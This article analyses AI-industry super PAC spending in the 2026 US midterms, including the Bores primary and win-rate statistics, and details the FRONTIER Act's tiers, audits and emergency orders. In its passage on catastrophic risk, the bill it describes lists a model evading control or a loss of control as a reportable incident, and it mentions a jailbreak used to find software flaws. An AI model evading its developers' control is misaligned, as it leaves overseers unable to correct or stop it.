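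Anthropic and Public First agree on most things, but Anthropic asks for more. When it announced its second gift in July, the company said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block dangerous models. Meta funds its own committees, so it has no similar gap between the company's positions and those of an executive's PAC.

### What the advertisements talk about

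*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often leave out AI. Leading the Future's Democratic committee told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA." Its Republican committee called Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First also changed its stance on Trump to suit the audience in ads supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas. None of these four ads mentions AI.

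Other reporters also found that the ads tend to avoid the subject of AI. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an industry-funded ad that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma." By April, AI-linked super PACs had put more than $2.8 million behind at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2026) describes generic committee names and ads that don't bring up AI. An earlier ad for Gober came closer to the subject than most, with a line about "promoting American technology investment" to beat China (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025).

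Some ads discuss technology. According to The Spokesman-Review, Public First planned one campaign supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's run for governor of Tennessee by praising her work on children's online safety, and another on Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips away from China. Public First later announced a $15 million project for Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). On the other side, Build American AI ran social media ads asking Congress for a national standard, and Leading the Future raised AI in its ads against Alex Bores.

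The usual explanation for leaving AI out is that voters care more about other issues, so ads about those issues are more likely to help a candidate win. Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worry about the cost of living and corruption. Campaigns in general made the same choice. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) reports that in broadcast ads for Senate races through 2 August, 38% of Republican airings and 29% of Democratic ones mentioned immigration, while 36% and 31% mentioned policing.

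Leading the Future has a further reason not to advertise its position on AI regulation, which is unpopular. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain AI safety rules even if that slowed development. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen as saying the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." An ad promising to stop states from regulating AI would probably hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

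That doesn't explain Public First's ads, since most voters agree with the group about safeguards. The group had also said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), so leaving AI out of its ads is a missed opportunity by its own standards. But the ads can be useful without persuading voters about AI, because the candidate knows who paid for them and may remember it when an AI bill comes up. Because the ads don't mention AI, a win by one of these candidates is poor evidence that voters share the donors' views on it.

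Some of the messaging didn't look like advertising. Transformer reports that a campaign linked to Leading the Future had paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Days earlier, OpenAI had said that groups working on AI policy shouldn't use such tactics.

### The charge that Leading the Future wants no real rules

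The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses Leading the Future of spending millions "to block the strongest AI safety measures." Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that Leading the Future's "sole purpose" was to oppose candidates who support regulation. The critics' best evidence is the $10 million campaign for federal preemption that Leading the Future and Build American AI ran in 2025. The moratorium before Congress that year included no federal safety duties. The network has also backed Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports barring states from regulating AI.

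Vlasto denies that the group opposes state laws and points to its support for the RAISE Act. Its spokesman says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework." Axios reports that the group has also endorsed three House Democrats, Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who have each said that AI needs regulation.

These endorsements have some value, but the network gave up little by making them. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act only after New York had weakened it, and Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill after it had passed. Neither endorsement commits the network to supporting similar duties in federal law, and "strong" and "responsible" could describe almost any bill. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found a related weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which specifies preemption "far more fully" than how to measure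 risk or who would assess it (Institute for Security and Technology).

The claim that Leading the Future wants no federal rules is therefore out of date, or at least hard to reconcile with what the group has endorsed since. More plausibly, it wants light rules and would accept a national ceiling in exchange for them. The group could rebut this by naming the duties it would support in a federal law. Preemption with nothing in return may be unattainable anyway. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval" of it.

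### The charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals

Critics of Anthropic suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that AI companies seeking permission to cooperate on safety were "asking for barriers to entry" and that it "sure sounds like moat digging" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). People close to the White House say the same about the safety rules that Anthropic and now OpenAI support.

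Anthropic replies that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that it wants to exempt smaller developers. The framework it published in June is largely consistent with this. It would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either had over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so an ordinary start-up would have no duties. The power to block models would also tend to affect the leading developer first, and Anthropic was the leading developer when a model alarmed Washington in April.

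The critics still have a point about companies near the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer earning $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The spending test could also cover a well-funded new lab with no revenue yet, which the state laws would treat as a small developer. Anthropic can fairly answer that such a lab could build a dangerous model before it sold anything, but the rule would still apply to the kind of company that might overtake Anthropic.

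Anthropic's position on China benefits it more directly. The company wants tighter controls on chips and action against "distillation," in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Both would hold back Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. There are real security reasons for these policies, and many members of Congress with no stake in Anthropic support chip controls. A policy can be good for both the company and the country, so Anthropic's motive is little help in judging it. A better test is whether the rule would reduce risk if a different company had proposed it. Independent evaluation passes that test fairly easily. A licensing system for evaluators would need more care, because a shortage of licensed evaluators could delay new entrants more than established developers.

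## Spending and results in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future and Public First each spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a New York state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and both networks claimed successes. It is hard to tell how much their spending affected any of these results.

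### The Bores primary

In October 2025, Bores entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from his House seat in central Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the winner, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores's platform went well beyond the RAISE Act and included independent safety testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch in case AI development turned catastrophic.

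Leading the Future began opposing Bores that November. Its Democratic committee, Think Big, spent $8.16 million against him (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026), while Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million supporting him (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026). Two smaller super PACs also helped him. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC, which received money from AI workers, spent $2.5 million. Together, the groups on Bores's side spent about $20.8 million, two and a half times as much as Leading the Future.

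Leading the Future ran ads attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees, though the network had named a Palantir co-founder among its own donors. It also criticized him for the help he got from rival PACs. NBC News reported that an ad from Public First's side warned that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat" and linked those billionaires to immigration raids. Voters probably would not have learned from these ads what the RAISE Act does.

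Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with about 39% of the vote to 34% for Bores, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11%.

Lasher had big advantages unrelated to AI. He had been an aide to Nadler and policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. With Bloomberg's money added to Leading the Future's, the two sides were nearly even, at about $18 million and $21 million.

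Bores also gained ground while the attacks were running. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May put the candidates within four points of each other, some with Bores ahead. On Kalshi, a prediction market, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Some observers concluded that the attacks had helped him by making him famous. The betting odds only weakly support that, because Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates' odds fell.

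A shift of two or three points from Lasher to Bores would have changed the result, so the $8 million could have been decisive. But without it, Bores would have had less national press coverage and much less money from AI safety donors, many of whom gave because Leading the Future had made him a target. Overall, the spending could have either hurt or helped him.

Lasher wasn't much of an ally for the industry. He had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act (WYSU, 2026), and he supported a national moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. So beating Bores was useful to Leading the Future mainly because of what other politicians would conclude from it.

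### The retreat after the primaries

Sledge analyzed federal filings shortly before the election and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then cut back sharply. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) puts their spending in the run-up to the general election at about $8.5 million. Only about 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races.

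Primaries are a sensible place for a group like this to spend. Fewer people vote in them, and voters can't choose by party label because the candidates usually all belong to the same party. The parties' own super PACs also tend to stay out, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) points out. In a safe seat, the primary winner is almost certain to go to Congress. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, also spent heavily in primaries in 2024, often on candidates who were already likely to win, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group.

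Even a primary win can be hard to credit to one group's spending. Think Big spent $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who won her primary in the Chicago suburbs, and Leading the Future counted Illinois among its early victories. But a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other Illinois candidate.

Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about data centers and AI. Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make a candidate known and to shape the candidate's views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations are plausible. The network kept advertising in the fall through its nonprofit, Build American AI, which spent over $5 million on television ads praising data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, according to Truthdig's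 *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. These ads endorsed nobody, so they don't appear in any candidate's total.

The table shows spending in some of the races that mattered most to the two networks. The figures come mainly from Transformer and Citation Needed.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: $15.0 million for him | Bores lost |
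| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| San Francisco House seat | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| North Carolina 4th | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (D) | Foushee won |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R) and $0.7 million against Singer's primary rival | Moskowitz won |
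| Colorado 8th | Public First: $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: over $0.5 million for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: over $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |

### Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina

Graham took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. By early October, Leading the Future's Republican committee had spent about $1.2 million on her, according to Citation Needed. As the race tightened, the network's new committee for supporters of data centers also began spending on her, and the total reached $5.2 million, more than three quarters of it spent in the last month.

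She got 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The winner, Democrat Annie Andrews, had campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Graham's opponents used the money against her. She said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers," and a Democratic group told voters in an ad that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign," according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. Brad Carson of Public First said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you."

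That claim is stronger than one race can support. Democrats won in many unlikely places that night, which probably explains most of the result. The network also increased its spending because she was already in trouble, so her defeat after heavy spending doesn't show that the money hurt her, though it clearly wasn't enough to save her.

### Wiener, Rutinel and other wins for the safety side

Two candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. One was Wiener, a California state senator who wrote SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

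Rutinel, a former Colorado legislator, made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign and unseated a Republican. Public First spent its candidate money in that race on ads against his opponent. His win is weaker evidence about the politics of frontier safety than Wiener's, because Colorado's AI Act dealt with unfair automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

Public First did worse with Republicans. In Florida, it helped Singer win his primary, but he lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

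Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, could also claim to have made examples of two candidates. It spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and more than $1 million opposing Flint in Montana, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Both men lost. The group also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. AI alone did not decide either race, so the caution about Bores applies here too.

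### Why the win records mislead

According to Bloomberg's count, published by NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). These win rates make Leading the Future look much more effective than Public First.

The 85% figure is not final because two of the 48 races, including the Mississippi Senate race, had no declared winner when Bloomberg counted. The network had won 41 of the 46 decided races, or 89%, and would end up with 41 to 43 wins out of 48.

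A much larger problem is that Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a fund whose money had no effect backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance. It could expect 38 wins from the first group and four from the second, for a total of 42, one more than Leading the Future's count. A second fund with no effect that backed seven safe candidates and ten underdogs, each with a one-in-three chance, could expect about ten wins out of 17, the same as Public First. These odds are invented, but they show that both networks could have had the records they did without changing a single result.

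Leading the Future also added races late in the campaign. Records that Scripps News reviewed in September showed it spending in 36 House and Senate races, and by late November Citation Needed counted 50. Adding safe candidates in the fall is a cheap way to improve a win-loss record. It may also earn some goodwill from people who will soon vote on AI bills, which could matter more to the donors.

Both groups' results look different when weighted by money. Bores, who lost, was one of Public First's 17 candidates but accounted for 57% of its independent expenditures. Leading the Future spent about $29 million supporting candidates, roughly a fifth of it on Graham, Flint and Buckhout. The count of 48 covers only candidates it supported, so it leaves out the group's biggest single expense, the campaign against Bores.

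Both networks spent money on some of the same candidates, so those candidates' results don't help compare the networks. One was Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, as Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* and Transformer show. Hern had Trump's endorsement and was already the frontrunner in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

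### Which spending total to use

News reports give totals for AI election spending that range from $29 million to well over $100 million, and most of these totals are accurate for what they measure.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $29 million | Support for candidates by pro-industry groups |
| $44 million | Both networks' candidate spending through June |
| $59 million | Both networks' spending shortly before the election |
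| $64 million | Both networks' independent expenditures by about 1 December |
| $117 million | All midterm spending by both networks, including issue ads, grants and state races |

The $29 million is Newsweek's figure, as reported in Financial Express. It closely matches Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates and excludes the $8.2 million spent against Bores. Including that brings the total to $37.3 million, the figure Citation Needed finds in the filings. The $44 million comes from a CNBC analysis reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), and the $59 million is the sum of the two parts of Sledge's analysis. The $117 million is the sum of Bloomberg's figures for the two networks.

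The sources disagree more about Bores. Citation Needed reports that Public First spent $13.2 million on him, while Transformer reports $15.03 million. The primary ended in June, so later ads can't explain the difference. The trackers probably treat amended reports differently. Transformer replaces a report when a committee amends it, according to its *About This Tracker*, and Bloomberg also uses $15 million, so the higher figure looks safer. Outside AI money in the race came to about $29 million, including spending by the two smaller super PACs and Leading the Future. The widely quoted $27 million figure dates from the week of the primary.

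Truthdig's figure for donations to Leading the Future's main super PAC, $125.8 million, is too high because it counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice.

Some of the spending missing from federal candidate filings can be traced. For Leading the Future, this includes Build American AI's ads in three states and over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. For Public First, it includes the $3 million for the committee supporting Wiener.

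These sums are large for a single issue but small for an American election. Candidates and groups raised more than $16 billion in this cycle, according to Arab48, so even the $117 million is less than 1% of the total. Fairshake spent $166 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, about half of it in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. Two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but that it isn't clear what form the policy will take.

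The 56% can't be taken as support for frontier safety rules. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of electricity bills, noise, or water and land use. A voter worried about losing a job to AI would have given the same answer as one worried about biological weapons. So would a voter who wanted more AI, though the other result suggests that few voters felt that way.

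A voter can name several major factors, so calling AI "a major factor" does not mean it was the most important one. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be true if AI mattered to many people but was the top issue for few.

Opposition to data centers is easier to document. A Gallup survey cited by Financial Express found that seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their own communities, and 43 cities voted in November to restrict them. Sherrod Brown of Ohio and several other winning Democrats campaigned on the issue. Nobody asked whether people who voted against data centers also favor testing frontier models, though they may well.

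In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about three quarters said that support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. Such questions tend to exaggerate the effect on votes, since the pollster tells respondents something most voters never hear. The connection would hurt a candidate mainly where an opponent advertises it, as one did against Graham.

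### What the money achieved

Political scientists have long had trouble measuring the effect of campaign spending because donors favor likely winners and also give to candidates in trouble. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), Steven Levitt tried to get around this by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that the candidates and district stayed much the same while the spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

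Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found even more discouraging results for general elections in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and canvassing, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

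This research fits what happened in 2026. It suggests that the networks were wise to prefer primaries and that some of their primary spending probably moved votes. But no one can know how the Bores race would have gone without the ads, and a margin of four or five points is small enough that any of several causes could have been decisive.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that a super PAC network can influence lawmakers whose races it never enters. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that an interest group can get much of its influence by threatening to give money to an opponent, without ever having to spend it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future had wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety."

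Experimental evidence suggests that politicians respond to threats of this general kind. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent state legislators letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those who got the letters were later less likely to have fact-checkers or reporters challenge their accuracy. But a letter about fact-checking is very different from an $8 million ad campaign, and being more careful with facts is a smaller sacrifice for a politician than dropping a popular bill.

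Most of the visible evidence on AI suggests that the Bores campaign did not frighten people off. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the tech industry. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. The crypto network Fairshake helped unseat Brown, its most famous target, in 2024, but he returned to the Senate in 2026.

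But if fear of super PAC spending were deterring legislators, the effect would be hard to see, because a legislator who decides not to introduce an AI bill seldom announces the reason. A fair test would compare members' votes before and after the Bores primary and check whether members who could face a well-funded primary challenger changed more than those who couldn't.

Not all the candidates Leading the Future helped have adopted its positions. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids." Jimmy Panetta of California, who received about $600,000, was closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

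The money may have bought access even where it didn't buy agreement. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports another experiment, in which Kalla and Broockman had an activist group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors. Paying for $1 million of helpful ads may well earn similar treatment.

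Access is most useful to a group that wants to block legislation. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a strict AI bill would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

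## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The bill with the most bipartisan support is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would turn most of the requirements in state frontier laws into federal ones, have licensed outsiders judge whether the biggest companies' safeguards are good enough, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. It would also bar states from regulating the same subjects. Trahan is now rewriting that provision, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes.

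### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue over the past 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
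| AI development spending over the past 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Report on each new model; report safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; summarize risks from internal use every three months; register and pay a fee | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

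The FRONTIER Act sets a much lower revenue threshold for large developers than the states' $500 million in a single year. A lab that spends heavily but brings in only a little revenue would be exempt from most of SB 53 but subject to most of the FRONTIER Act.

A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to reach a higher tier. A lab that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, praised the spending threshold for sparing start-ups. It does spare them, since few small companies spend $1 billion on AI, but that makes the revenue threshold mostly redundant for this purpose. The revenue threshold's main effect is to exempt rich labs that don't have a product yet.

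### Catastrophic risks and incidents

Much like the state laws, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and involves weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes by a model, or a model evading control. But the bill's list of weapons also includes cyber weapons, which matters because the state definitions do not fit well when a human hacker directs an attack with a model's help.

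The list of reportable incidents is also broader. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody got hurt, and so would any loss of control. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although it could have disputed the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill doesn't define. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, appeared to have that break-in in mind when she said at the bill's introduction that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

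Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and sue over violations. The bill would not require anyone to notify the victim of a break-in.

### Who judges the safeguards

A large developer would write its own safety framework, as it does under the state laws, but the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by Commerce. That would make it harder to comply by promising very little. How much harder would depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, who would write the requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The bill authorizes no money for the job beyond fees that cover the cost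 of registration.

Every large developer would also hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. This audit closely resembles the Illinois one, including the ban on financial ties between the developer and the auditor.

The bigger innovation is that very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by Commerce to judge whether the safeguards themselves are adequate. At least every six months, the organization would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the organization would have seven days to say whether that was enough. By day 30, the developer would have to send Commerce that opinion and publish the original report with sensitive details removed.

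The organization would judge safeguards against a standard the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer would meet it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 billion, so a model with that risk would pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion.

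Regulators weigh benefits against risks when they approve drugs, and a rule that allowed no risk would ban every useful model. But drug regulators have clinical trials, whereas nobody can measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. A developer could justify almost any risk by predicting large enough benefits. The people at risk also may not be the ones who benefit.

A bad report would not by itself block a model. The bill would fine developers for failing to hire a verification organization, denying it access or not responding to its report, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The Commerce Department could write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Where the rules did not require action, the developer could explain publicly why it disagreed and carry on, unless the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk. In that case, the organization would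 have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

A Commerce Secretary who disliked the system could also delay it. The duty to hire a verification organization begins a year after the department licenses the first one that has room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing that license.

The organizations would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, probably few would take the job or insure those who did. The bill relies on licensing instead. Commerce would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An organization could keep its license by showing that it had warned the developer and the developer hadn't listened, which gives it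 a good reason to put its doubts in writing.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The order could apply to training and to use inside the company as well as to sales. The process would have two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.
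2. The Secretary issues a final order, with a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal, also for up to 90 days, needs a new finding.

Except to bring a constitutional claim, a developer could not go to court until the second stage, and then only in the federal district court in Washington. A model could therefore be unavailable for 45 days before a judge reviewed the evidence, and for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Both are long delays in an industry where a new generation of models arrives every few weeks.

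The bill's approach is still much better than the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which happened without a published standard or a hearing. Under the bill, every order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems aimed at episodes like the one in June, but might not have prevented that one. That dispute was over a jailbreak that helped find software flaws, and officials could have said they were enforcing export policy rather than preventing a catastrophe.

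The bill does not require the government to test a model or approve it before release. OpenAI's June proposal would have required CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

### One developer's duties and fines

Suppose a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the past 36 months, has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. It would pass both tests for the top tier and so have every duty in the bill. It would have to publish a safety framework, a report with each new model, the yearly audit and the twice-yearly assessment. It would also have to keep its registration up to date and send the Commerce Department incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from its own use of its models.

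If the developer refused to let its verification organization see its safety records, it would face a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Other violations have different daily limits.

| Violation lasting 30 days | Maximum per day | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| Denying access to the verification organization | $1 million | $30 million |
| Operating without a current registration | $10,000 | $300,000 |
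| Breaking an emergency order | $10 million | $300 million |

The $30 million penalty is about 1.5% of the company's $2 billion average yearly revenue. That isn't crippling, but it is ten times the highest state fine for a single violation and keeps growing until the company complies. Anyone who willfully broke an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

If the same company had spent $9 billion instead of $12 billion, it would be in the middle tier. It would still need the yearly audit, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

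### Thresholds that can only rise

The new Under Secretary could issue regulations raising the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them.

This is a serious flaw because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, or 1.25 × 10^25. A developer could then build a model as dangerous as one the law covers today without having any duties under the law.

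The drafting is also inconsistent. The Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking efficiency gains into account. Those gains are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the Under Secretary would have no power to lower it.

One argument for letting the thresholds rise is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number could eventually cover ordinary companies whose models are harmless by the standards of the day. The leading developers would stay above a rising line because they will also keep using more computing. But rising thresholds would miss companies a year or two behind them, whose models could do what alarmed Washington in April 2026. Letting officials move the thresholds in both directions would address both problems, although companies would be less certain about who is covered.

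### From a three-year freeze to a floor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June they released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, and asked for comments.

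The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happened after a company deployed a model, and their general laws would have stood. The main federal duties on frontier developers would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft's wording suggests that it would override the California and Illinois frontier laws, and Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* understated the draft's effect, reporting that it would not override the California and Illinois laws. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers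 publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-leads Public First, called the preemption a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the other critics. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

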